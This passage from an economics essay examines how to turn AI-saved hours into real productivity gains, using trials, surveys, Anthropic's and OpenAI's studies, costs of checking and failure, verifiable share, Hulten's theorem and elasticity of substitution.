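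| Yu and colleagues: volunteers doing very short tasks | Chatbot, study published in 2026 | 7.5 seconds less out of 94 | 8% |

The savings were larger on self-contained assignments set by researchers than in people's usual jobs. The customer support result comes from a company that gave staff the tool in stages, so it is slightly weaker evidence than a randomized trial. In the writing experiment, AI also raised quality scores by more than 10 percent, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest, so the 40 percent saving understates the gain.

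The first four used tools that are now several generations old. Copilot in 2022 mostly suggested the next few lines of code while the programmer typed, and the support assistant ran on a model older than ChatGPT. In its report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the relevant surveys from 2025 or later. When surveys show bigger savings than trials, part of the difference may be that the models have improved. Up-to-date trials are also getting harder to run, because the better AI becomes, the more extra effort participants need to do the same work without it.

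Newer models would very probably save more time on the tasks in the table, but a trial should still show a smaller saving than Anthropic's figure. In a trial, researchers choose the task and time participants until they hand in finished work. Claude's users choose their own tasks, and they bring the ones they expect Claude to be good at. People could save 80 percent of their time on work they select for AI and only 20 percent on work they are given.

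### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

These comparisons all assume that somebody would have done the work without AI. But much of what AI produces is work that nobody would have done otherwise, and this is the most serious problem with counting hours.

Suppose a firm buys 100 market reports a year from freelancers at $50 each. AI cuts the price to $5, and the firm now buys 1,000. On the 100 reports it used to buy, it saves $45 each, or $4,500. Valuing all 1,000 at the old price gives a saving of $45,000. But the firm chose not to buy the other 900 at $50, so they weren't worth that much to it. They must be worth at least $5, or it wouldn't buy them now. The real gain is therefore between $4,500 and $45,000.

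Where it falls depends on how quickly the value of each additional report declines. On a straight-line demand curve, the 101st report is worth nearly $50 to the firm and the 1,000th is worth $5. The extra 900 reports then bring an average gain of $22.50 each, or $20,250 in total. Adding the $4,500 gained on the original 100 gives $24,750.

The straight line is only an assumption. If the firm instead spends $5,000 a year on reports whatever they cost, it still buys 100 at $50 and 1,000 at $5, but the value of each extra report drops faster at first. The gain is then $5,000 × ln 10, or about $11,500. So two firms can buy the same number of reports at the same prices before and after AI, while one gains more than twice as much as the other. The logarithm in Anthropic's national estimate comes from this second assumption, that people keep spending the same share of their time on a task as it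 gets cheaper.

Suppose a firm used to buy 100 reports from freelancers, at $50 and one hour each, and now has AI write 1,000. The AI has done 1,000 human-equivalent hours of work. Valuing each hour at $50 overstates the firm's gain almost twofold if its demand curve is a straight line, and fourfold if its budget for reports is fixed. Only 100 hours of human labor are now free for other work, because people spent only 100 hours on the reports before. Adding 1,000 hours to the country's labor supply would therefore count 900 hours of work that the firm had previously decided to do without.

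Statisticians face the same problem when they measure the cost of living after prices change, and the economics behind it is a century old. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) applies it to workers who choose how to spend their time, and shows that the gain equals the area under the demand curve between the old and new time per task. Multiplying the time saved per task by the old number of tasks understates the gain, and multiplying it by the new number overstates it. In an example from METR's note, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes, and each document or change takes an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight changes. The old day's work would now take 25 percent less time, which is a 33 percent rise in productivity. The new day's work would once have taken twelve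 hours, which looks like a 50 percent rise. If documents and code changes are equally important and neither is much use without the other, the rise in value is about 41 percent.

When AI makes a task five times faster instead of twice as fast, the three figures become 67, 200 and 124 percent. The bigger the speedup, the less we can infer about value from the hours. Both limits assume that people choose their tasks sensibly. METR concedes that people act on the speedup they believe in, and most of the speedup that Yu and colleagues' participants perceived was not real. Someone who switches to a task because AI seems to make it quick may gain less than the lower limit.

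METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks", after someone who drives a Cadillac because it now costs the same as a Toyota. One of the two researchers behind *Formal Uplift* uses a coding agent to build personal apps that would once have taken months of effort. Measured in hours, the saving is enormous, but he wrote practically no apps for himself before the agent could do it, so he evidently didn't value them much. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a draft essay by Cunningham (2026), gives the example of spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. By the hours method this doubles his output, since he gets sixteen hours of work into an eight-hour day, but he thinks his real gain is much smaller.

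The available evidence suggests that such work is common, though it is hard to say how common. Anthropic's own engineers and researchers estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. On the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, they chose among bands 20 percentage points wide, so the figure is imprecise. In Anthropic's June survey of Claude users, 82 percent reported that AI had widened the scope of their work, almost as many as the 86 percent who reported gains in speed.

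At JetBrains, 44 people described work they had done in the past month only because they had a coding agent, and just one of them added that it would have happened anyway, but more slowly. They were asked specifically about such work, so their answers don't show how much of it there is. The work consisted of prototypes, internal tools, and repairs to code that the person had never seen before. A quarter described jobs they would otherwise have put off or given to someone else. If a colleague would have done the job, AI saved that colleague's time. Agarwal and colleagues also found that reported savings rose with the range of uses, from a median of 3 hours a week among people who used the agent only for coding to 10 among those who used it for at least two other kinds of work. Some of those extra hours probably belong to work that nobody would have done by hand.

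METR asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. In a 40-hour week, a person working three times as fast does what used to take 120 hours, a gain of 80 hours. The answers about value correspond to a gain of 16 to 40 hours. Even by the workers' own estimates, then, the gain in hours overstated the gain in value by a factor of two to five. METR suspects that the value figures are also too high, and its own staff gave the lowest. The respondents were mostly heavy users of AI, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

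Bick, Blandin and Deming ask how much longer the same work would take without AI, but that work may include things people would have skipped before AI. Their 2.17 percent is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a middle estimate, although the highest answer option cuts off the largest savings, which lowers the figure. METR makes a related criticism of Anthropic's 1.8 percent. Anthropic used the share of time that people spent on each type of task before AI, which should make its estimate cautious, but it took the speedup from the jobs that people actually bring to Claude. Translating a paragraph may go five times faster with Claude, but O*NET's entry for translators also covers legal documents and scientific works, where the speedup may be much smaller. Applying the paragraph's speedup to a translator's whole week would overstate the gain.

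The working estimate from Google's API traffic was 4.6 million workers, or about 9 billion hours a year. That work is worth about $360 billion at $39 an hour, which is Anthropic's $55 divided by 1.4 hours, but only $46 billion at the $5 or so that an hour of AI work costs. The high figure is right only if businesses would have hired people for all of it, and the low figure only if no hour is worth more than what the AI costs. Neither condition is plausible. The work could even be worth more than the wage because, as Anthropic points out, finding someone for a 90-minute job and explaining it also takes time.

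To narrow the range, researchers need to know how demand falls as AI work gets more expensive, and they can't learn this from transcripts or surveys of hours. Cunningham suggests measuring it by deliberately slowing AI down. If people had to wait five minutes for every answer, they would drop requests worth less than five minutes to them. Repeating this with longer waits would trace out the whole demand curve.

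## Failed attempts, checking and correction

Even when a task is worth doing, an hour of AI work frees an hour of human time only if the result is usable and somebody can tell that it is. Suppose a task takes a person *h* minutes. Handing it to AI costs *s* minutes for writing instructions and *r* minutes for checking what comes back. With probability *p* the output is usable. When it isn't, the person does the task by hand after all, so the average time with AI is s + r + (1 − p) × h. Subtracting that from h gives the net saving:

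*minutes saved = p × h − s − r*

Suppose a person needs 90 minutes to write a summary. If the instructions take 5 minutes, checking takes 20, and 67 percent of the summaries are usable, AI saves about 35 minutes on average. The gross figure, which ignores failures and the time spent on instructions and checking, would be 90 minutes. Users may well remember saving more than 35 minutes, because they save 65 minutes about two times out of three and lose 25 when the summary is unusable.

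The saving is zero when p equals (s + r) ÷ h, or 0.28 here. Below that, people finish sooner without AI. A 30-minute task with the same 25 minutes of instructing and checking would need a success rate of 83 percent to break even. This is probably why AI helped so little with the small tasks that Yu and colleagues gave their volunteers.

Output is often partly usable. If a person can repair a fifth of the summaries in 30 minutes each instead of starting again, the average saving rises from 35 to 47 minutes.

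### Missed errors and second tries

The formula assumes that checking catches every mistake. Say it catches a share *d* of the bad outputs, and each one that slips through eventually costs *L* minutes to put right. The saving becomes:

*p × h − s − r − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × (L − h)*

If checks catch 90 percent of the bad summaries, about one task in thirty goes out with a mistake. If each mistake takes five hours to fix, the average saving falls from 35 minutes to 28, and if each takes 19 hours, the saving falls to zero.

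People can also skip the check, which saves 20 minutes each time but lets every mistake through. In this example, skipping it saves time overall as long as a mistake wastes less than about two and a half hours, so it is sensible for an internal memo but foolish for a tax return. If a colleague or client loses that time instead, an employee saves time on every draft they forward unread.

When a draft fails, the person can ask for another instead of writing it by hand. If each attempt takes 25 minutes and succeeds 67 percent of the time, a second try raises the average saving to 47 minutes, and unlimited tries raise it to 53. But failures tend to repeat, so a model that misread a contract once is likely to misread it again. When the chance of success on the next try drops below 28 percent, doing the job by hand is quicker.

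*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated an employee using an AI agent for software repairs, with one language model playing the employee and another doing the work. When the simulated employee was instructed to keep asking for more, the agent solved 48.8 percent of the repairs and used 21,100 tokens per task. When the employee was told to get a correct result cheaply, the agent solved 48.2 percent with 9,400 tokens. Persistence raised success on the hardest repairs from 25 to 40 percent but slightly lowered it on the easier ones. If AI labor were measured in tokens, the persistent employee would appear to have used more than twice as much for practically the same number of repairs.

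### OpenAI's calculation for office work

At OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did a version of the net-hours calculation for professional work in *GDPval*. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their past work into 1,320 test tasks across 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other members of the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

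Experts estimated that the average task took them 404 minutes. Graders took 109 minutes to review a model's work, which the researchers timed with software. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, a ninetieth of the expert's time, and its work won 39 percent of the comparisons with the expert's. The researchers assumed that an expert tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the model's version is worse. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert saves 44 minutes and works 1.12 times as fast.

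| Model | Win rate | Model's speed alone | With review, one try | With review, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A figure below 1 means the expert would have finished sooner without AI. GPT-4o was the fastest model but the only one that slowed its users down. Repeated tries lost them even more time, because each one took nearly two more hours to review and had a one-in-eight chance of success. The break-even win rate on these tasks is about 28 percent, and o4-mini's win rate was barely higher.

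The calculation probably understates the time the models save. Patwardhan and colleagues count every lost comparison as a failure, but when they had other experts re-examine GPT-5's losing work, the experts most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human version, and rated only about 29 percent of it bad or catastrophic. If the rest was usable, p rises from 39 to 82 percent, the saving from 44 minutes to 219, and the speedup from 1.12 to 2.2. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time it takes to review a human colleague's work, which most offices spend anyway.

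Two omissions have the opposite effect. The formula has no term for the time spent writing instructions, because the professionals had already written long and precise ones. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse, so in practice a high p requires a higher s. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Experts called about 3 percent of GPT-5's losses catastrophic, or nearly one task in 50. If reviewers missed all of them, each would have to do harm equal to about 200 hours of work to cancel the 219-minute saving per task, and in medicine or law some would.

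GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models are considerably better. But if these experts kept reviewing everything a model produced, even one that never failed and answered instantly would make them only about 3.7 times as fast. Further gains would have to come from less checking.

These results allow a crude conversion from gross to net hours. On the working estimate, Google's API traffic was equivalent to about 4.6 million workers. If that traffic consisted of tasks like these and people reviewed every result, subtracting failures and checking would leave the equivalent of 0.5 million to 2.5 million workers. But nobody reviews most of what API software produces, so part of the loss appears later, as mistakes.

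### How often the output is usable

In its January 2026 report on Claude use, Anthropic had Claude judge from transcripts whether each task succeeded. In traffic from other companies' software, the success rate fell from about 60 percent on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45 percent on tasks of more than five hours, reaching 50 percent at about three and a half hours. In Claude.ai conversations, it fell to 50 percent at about 19 hours. Anthropic warns that users choose the tasks. Users also split long jobs into steps and correct Claude as it goes, so the 19-hour figure partly reflects their good judgment. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks, and its value depended on whether users could judge its output.

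Patwardhan and colleagues also found that success falls as tasks get longer, with the highest win rates on tasks under two hours. Delegating long tasks can still be worthwhile despite the lower success rate. If instructing and checking always take 28 percent of the time a person would need for the task, as in the OpenAI calculation, a half-hour task with a 60 percent success rate saves about 10 minutes on average, and a six-hour task with a 45 percent success rate saves about an hour.

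*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If checking the work takes 28 percent of the time a person would need to do the task, delegating these tasks went from losing time on average to saving it. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to customers, so a team that delegates only monitoring gains far more than the average suggests.

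The value of p also depends on who decides what counts as success. Coding benchmarks mostly run automated tests, but a software project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR had maintainers review solutions by 2024 and 2025 agents that had passed the tests of one standard benchmark, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built its FrontierCode 2.0 test around whether a maintainer would merge the change. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on it in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

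### How long people spend instructing and checking

Most checking happens outside the chat, so transcripts are poor evidence about it, and Anthropic's estimate of an 80 percent time saving leaves it out. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring net hours saved. A language model read summaries of coding sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the successful work alone, excluding failures and time spent setting up the agents. But it counted a task as failed only if the user explicitly objected, so code that a user later deleted without comment still counted as a saving.

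The best measurement of the whole process comes from METR's randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers who knew their projects well listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Using AI increased the time they took by 19 percent. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

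Every term in the formula reduced the time AI could save the developers. They knew the code so well that h, the time they would have needed without AI, was small. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and they had to read, test and often clean up the others before rejecting them. Someone new to the same project would have needed longer without AI and might have saved time with the same tools.

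METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The tools presumably helped most with those tasks, so the trial very likely understates the gain. METR therefore redesigned the trial, and it believes that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

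Usage data also suggest that less time goes to repairs than before. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half between October 2025 and April 2026. Sessions succeeded more often when the user had more expertise, so the same model's p depends on who is using it.

Surveys suggest that rework takes substantial time in ordinary offices too. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, reported in January 2026 that employees spend nearly 40 percent of the time AI saves them correcting, rewriting and verifying its output. Niederhoffer and colleagues (*Harvard Business Review*, 2025) surveyed about 1,150 American desk workers. Forty percent said that in the past month they had received AI-made work that looked finished but wasn't, and they estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal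 with. Both surveys rely on memory, and both come from companies with something to sell. The second did ask recipients, whose lost time is left out when users report how much time AI saves them.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

At Anthropic, agents produce far more than people can check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, using personnel records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars, internal messages and 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1.

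Those are agent hours. According to Park's detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the researchers added up the time of every subagent, a helper that an agent starts to work alongside it. They included time spent generating text and running tools, and excluded waits of more than 30 minutes. An agent that starts 20 helpers for half an hour therefore logs more than ten hours, even if all 20 search for the same bug and one finds it. For employees, the researchers multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week, so the ratio of agent to human hours is too high if Anthropic's staff work longer than that. The ratio also leaves out agents that run without anyone directing them. With those included, agent hours had already passed human hours in March, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study.

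Output per person also rose. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as in December 2025, sales representatives closed more deals, and legal staff processed more contracts. But Anthropic had tripled in size within a year and its revenue was growing fast, which would help salespeople close more deals even without AI. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, adjusting for each person's usual output and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. They counted engineers as adopters from the first month in which they used agents at least five times. Output rose significantly after adoption. The researchers concede that engineers did not adopt at random times, and someone may well begin using agents just as a project starts to need a lot of new code.

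Commits measure volume, and the gain in value is probably smaller. According to The State of AI, an earlier Anthropic report from June 2026 described an eightfold rise in merged code as an overstatement of the true gain. The median estimate in a staff poll was about fourfold. Both figures are well above the 50 percent boost that Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported in its earlier staff survey. Outside engineering, the study has a few individual estimates. One account executive thought Claude had automated about 20 percent of their routine work, and another employee had found time for 30 percent more client meetings.

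More code could also mean worse code. To test this, the researchers compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the project. They found no significant difference in how much of it engineers deleted or reversed within 90 days. This is good evidence that agents make mistakes no more often than people do, at least mistakes that come to light within three months. But if the error rate is constant and there are five times as many commits, there are still about five times as many errors to find and repair.

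Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They took the output tokens from each department's Claude sessions, counted 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. For non-technical staff, the reading would take about half the working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the weekly reading hours by department: 12 for marketing and communications, 26 for legal and policy, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

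Engineers don't read all of the agents' output, and most of it isn't worth reading, since agents write long notes to themselves on the way to a result. The 424 hours are therefore a poor estimate of r. But 250 words a minute is too fast for the parts that matter, because people check a contract or a piece of code more slowly than they read a novel. The 424 hours also provide a rough test of the token method. They imply 8.5 million output tokens per engineer each week. If these agents read as much for each token they write as the RE-Bench agents did, they process about 100 million tokens per engineer each working day. At 10 million tokens per worker, that equals ten extra workers per engineer. No measure of output in the study suggests a gain that large.

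Agents in these sessions spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time waiting for a person to respond. One employee described having "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026). To manage the agents, employees wrote standing instructions, built monitoring dashboards, and set agents to review one another's work. The share of Claude sessions spent on this management work rose from 10 to 22 percent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The 22 percent figure comes from an automatic classification of 2,000 one-line chat summaries and covers only employees' sessions with Claude, though Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports it as a share of their time. The median employee also spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. Managing agents counts toward s in the net-hours formula, but it isn't part of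 any one task, so an estimate that adds up savings task by task will miss it.

Anthropic published only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't reproduce its results, and the company sells the product it is assessing. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted by the *Guardian* questioned Anthropic's motives and the report's framing shortly before the company was due to go public. Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, noted that the study names human attention as the bottleneck without discussing whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

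### The verifiable share of AI labor

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around this shortage of human attention. It has two costs. The cost to automate a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and on how long the world takes to reveal a mistake. As the two costs diverge, agents can do more and more work that people can't afford to check. The fraction that people can afford to check is the verifiable share, and in simplified form:

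*productive AI labor = verifiable share × total agent labor*

If agents work six hours for every human hour and people can verify a tenth of that work, the productive part is 0.6 hours. Adding chips to run twice as many agents, without adding checking capacity, doubles gross hours but halves the share people can verify, so the productive part stays at 0.6 hours.

Catalini and colleagues use the model to explain why AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. They sort work by whether it is cheap to automate and whether it is affordable to verify, and they worry about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They argue that firms will have agents do this work anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the cost of mistakes. An employee who forwards unread drafts has the same incentive on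 a small scale. Measured activity then rises while errors accumulate unnoticed.

The model is a theory, and its central claim is too strong for much everyday work, because unverified output can still be useful. In the 90-minute example, when a mistake only means redoing the task, using the output unchecked saves 55 minutes on average, while checking it first saves 35. Multiplying by the verifiable share makes sense for work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as audits, medical decisions or security software, but it undercounts AI's contribution to memos and first drafts. Anthropic's 90-day figures also don't show the hidden damage that Catalini and colleagues predict, though they wouldn't include flaws that nobody has noticed.

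Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of people who can check work to shrink. Professionals learn to judge work by first doing routine tasks themselves, and firms are handing those tasks to agents. Anthropic's hiring fits this prediction. Junior staff fell from 27 percent of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and about a third of machine learning managers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people. It will take years to find out whether a shortage of experienced checkers follows.

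### Whether AI can do the checking

If AI could reliably check AI's work, r would fall toward zero and the verifiable share would rise toward 100 percent, so the dispute over whether it can matters more for net hours than any other. Catalini and colleagues call using AI this way a tempting shortcut that produces false confidence, because the checker is likely to have the same blind spots as the model it checks.

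Suppose AI writes 100 of the 90-minute summaries, and 33 of them are bad. An AI reviewer that catches 80 percent of the bad ones and passes all the good ones approves 74, of which 91 percent are usable. A person could then reasonably check only a sample. If the reviewer shares most of the writer's blind spots and catches only 20 percent, it approves 93, of which 72 percent are usable. The person can't tell which reviewer they have from the approvals alone, and would have to check quite a few summaries by hand.

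There is some evidence that AI checking works. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to judge the same comparisons as their experts. It agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. They also told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them, and had a second copy of the model pick the best of four attempts. The share of its slide presentations with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. That raised p without using any human time. But formatting errors are among the easiest to spot, and choosing the better of two documents is easier than noticing that both contain the same wrong number. There is also evidence of the bias that worries Catalini and colleagues. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models used as judges tend to recognize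 and favor their own writing.

The case for AI checking is strongest when the checker has something independent to compare the work with. A program either passes its tests or fails, and a reviewer with the original invoices can catch a total that the writer made up. Most of the code at Anthropic can be tested this way, which may be one reason agents' code holds up there although people read little of it. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, as maintainers showed when they rejected working code. Market forecasts and legal strategies have no comparable tests.

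Firms may also prefer to leave part of the work to people even when better AI is available. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated the cost of training AI systems to higher accuracy and found that the last few percentage points can cost many times as much as all the earlier ones. It is therefore often cheapest to use a fairly good system and have people handle what it can't. For computer vision, they estimated that a single firm would find it worthwhile to automate work accounting for about 11 percent of the wages paid for suitable tasks, usually by automating only part of a task. Much more becomes worthwhile when one developer spreads the cost over many firms, and people then keep only a small remainder of each task. Large language models are already shared by many firms, so the human share of these tasks may shrink faster than the 11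 percent suggests.

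## Why saved hours do not become equal output

Net hours measure how much human time AI has freed. How much the economy gains depends on how people use that time and on the parts of their work that AI did not speed up. In the imaginary office that wrote market reports, AI freed 36 hours a week, but the office finished only one extra report because every report had to wait for the same senior partner.

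Economists call two tasks complements if doing more of one makes the other more valuable. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives the example of weaving cotton and packing cotton goods. If the packing machine is already running at its limit, packing is the bottleneck, so faster weaving saves resources but can't raise the output of cotton goods. Many jobs work the same way, as the economist Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* For example, a cook who gets most of a recipe right can still spoil the dish.

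### Adding up the gains with Hulten's theorem

Many estimates of AI's effect on national output use a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It adds up the gains on separate tasks without any information about how the tasks depend on one another:

*gain in output ≈ sum over all tasks of (share of total cost × logarithm of the speedup)*

The gain is in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all inputs. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent faster, output rises by about 0.1 percent. The speedup is measured by its natural logarithm, which is close to the percentage for small speedups but grows more slowly for large ones, so a doubling counts as 0.69 and a fivefold speedup as 1.61.

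The theorem holds because firms have already spread their spending so that the last dollar brings in about as much on one task as on another. When a task gets slightly cheaper, a firm gains the money it saves, and where it spends that money next makes almost no difference.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses the theorem and states its conditions. Production must have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The economy must be efficient, which rules out large monopoly profits and workers stuck in jobs where they produce too little. Firms must also put the freed workers and equipment to use somewhere else. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small gains but less so for larger ones, because large speedups change the cost shares.

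In one of their scenarios for 2030, labor makes up 60 percent of costs, AI can affect 30 percent of labor's tasks, and people use it 40 percent of the time when those tasks come up. Each use raises productivity by 57 percent, which is 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent. An exact solution of their model gives 2.9 percent, so the theorem is a good approximation for gains of this size.

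For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI can affect 14 percent of tasks, that people use it in a tenth of the cases where they could, and that each use raises productivity by 35 to 57 percent. These assumptions imply a TFP gain of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 percent since generative AI arrived. The worker survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, in which AI saved 2.17 percent of all working hours, implies a gain of about 1.3 percent before subtracting the cost of the AI. The survey estimate is higher mainly because respondents used AI in 6.3 percent of their working hours, while the first calculation assumes that AI has a part in only 1.4 percent of the economy's work.

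### The elasticity of substitution

Hulten's formula is less reliable for speedups as large as those in Claude's transcripts, which are fivefold or more. Suppose a financial adviser spends 20 hours a week writing reports and 20 hours meeting clients, and AI makes the writing five times faster. The formula multiplies writing's share of the cost, one half, by the natural log of 5, about 1.61. The result is 0.80, which converts back to 2.24 times the original output. Whether the adviser can produce that much depends on how well extra reports substitute for meetings.

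The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which the ratio of reports to meetings rises when the time needed for a report falls by 1 percent relative to the time needed for a meeting. At σ = 0, the adviser always needs the two in the same proportion. At σ = 0.5, cutting the relative time per report by 10 percent raises the ratio by about 5 percent. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the adviser divides the working week the same way however fast the writing gets, and Hulten's formula is exact.

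If the adviser can move time freely between the tasks, output relative to its old level is:

*[Σ s × a^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))*

Here *s* is the share of time each task took before AI, and *a* is its speedup. At σ = 0.5, the exponent σ − 1 is −0.5. Raising 5 to that power gives 0.447, and the unchanged meetings count as 1. The average of these two values is 0.724, and raising it to the power of −2 gives 1.91. The adviser now writes for about 12 hours and meets clients for 28, producing three times as many reports and holding 1.4 times as many meetings as before.

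Some people can't move their time like this, because clients, contracts or a timetable fix it. If the adviser keeps spending 20 hours on each task, the exponent changes:

*[Σ s × a^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

At σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the two tasks count as 0.2 and 1. Their average is 0.6, and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67 times the old level. The adviser writes five times as many reports, but most of them are of little use without more meetings.

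| σ | Fivefold speedup, time moves freely | Fivefold speedup, time shares fixed | Unlimited speedup, time moves freely | Unlimited speedup, time shares fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 1.67 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.24 | no limit | no limit |
| 1.5 | 2.62 | 2.49 | no limit | no limit |

The last two columns show the limit on output. If writing took no time, the adviser at σ = 0.5 could produce at most four times as much as before by spending all 40 hours in meetings, or twice as much if the meeting hours were fixed. A hundredfold speedup in writing already raises output to 3.3 times its original level, so further improvements in AI's writing are worth very little, while an hour of help with the meetings would be worth a great deal. If writing and meetings are substitutes, output has no limit, because the adviser can replace most of the meetings with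 reports.

### Anthropic's lower estimates

Anthropic originally applied Hulten's theorem directly and estimated that widespread use of AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. In its January 2026 report, it repeated the calculation with a million conversations from its chat service and a million records of API traffic, and both samples again gave 1.8 points. Anthropic then multiplied the time saving on each task by the share of attempts that succeeded, which reduced the figure to 1.2 points for chat and 1.0 for the API.

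To allow for complementarity, Anthropic combined the speedups inside each occupation with a formula like the adviser's and added up the occupations with Hulten's theorem. Tasks with no recorded AI use got no speedup, so they became the bottlenecks. Before any adjustment for failures, the gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 points at σ = 0.5 and between 2.2 and 2.6 points at σ = 1.5. With the adjustment, the gain at σ = 0.5 was 0.8 points for chat and 0.6 for the API. The corrections for complementarity and failures overlap, since a failed attempt matters less on a task where a faster result would have added little.

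A footnote shows that Anthropic used the fixed-time exponent, (σ − 1)/σ, which assumes that workers never move the hours AI frees to the tasks that need them. It therefore understates the gain for workers who can move their time. In an occupation where AI makes a fifth of the work three times faster, lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the gain by about a third with the fixed-time exponent and by a fifth with the exponent that lets time move freely. Anthropic's figure for chat also fell by a third, from 1.2 to 0.8, so it would probably be close to 1.0 if time could move freely.

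The choice of tasks affects the estimate more than either exponent does. Anthropic counted only tasks that made up at least 0.02 percent of the sample, or 200 conversations in a million. When tasks with as few as 15 conversations were included, the estimate was about 5 points a year, roughly three points higher, while failures and bottlenecks together lower it by only about one. Anthropic says it chose 0.02 percent because this reproduced its earlier result, so the second 1.8 does not independently confirm the first. Some cutoff is reasonable because the calculation applies the speedup to everyone in the occupation, and 15 conversations in a million are weak evidence that all of them could use AI for the task. But nothing in the data shows where the cutoff should be.

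### Evidence on σ

Anthropic tried several values of σ but did not estimate it. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to a 2019 study of three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. These studies almost always find an elasticity below 1. One review favored 0.3, one recent paper found 0.5 to 0.7, and another found 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as an upper limit on σ because they include two responses to cheaper machines. Firms use more machines for the tasks machines already do, which σ measures, and they also hand machines new tasks, which σ excludes.

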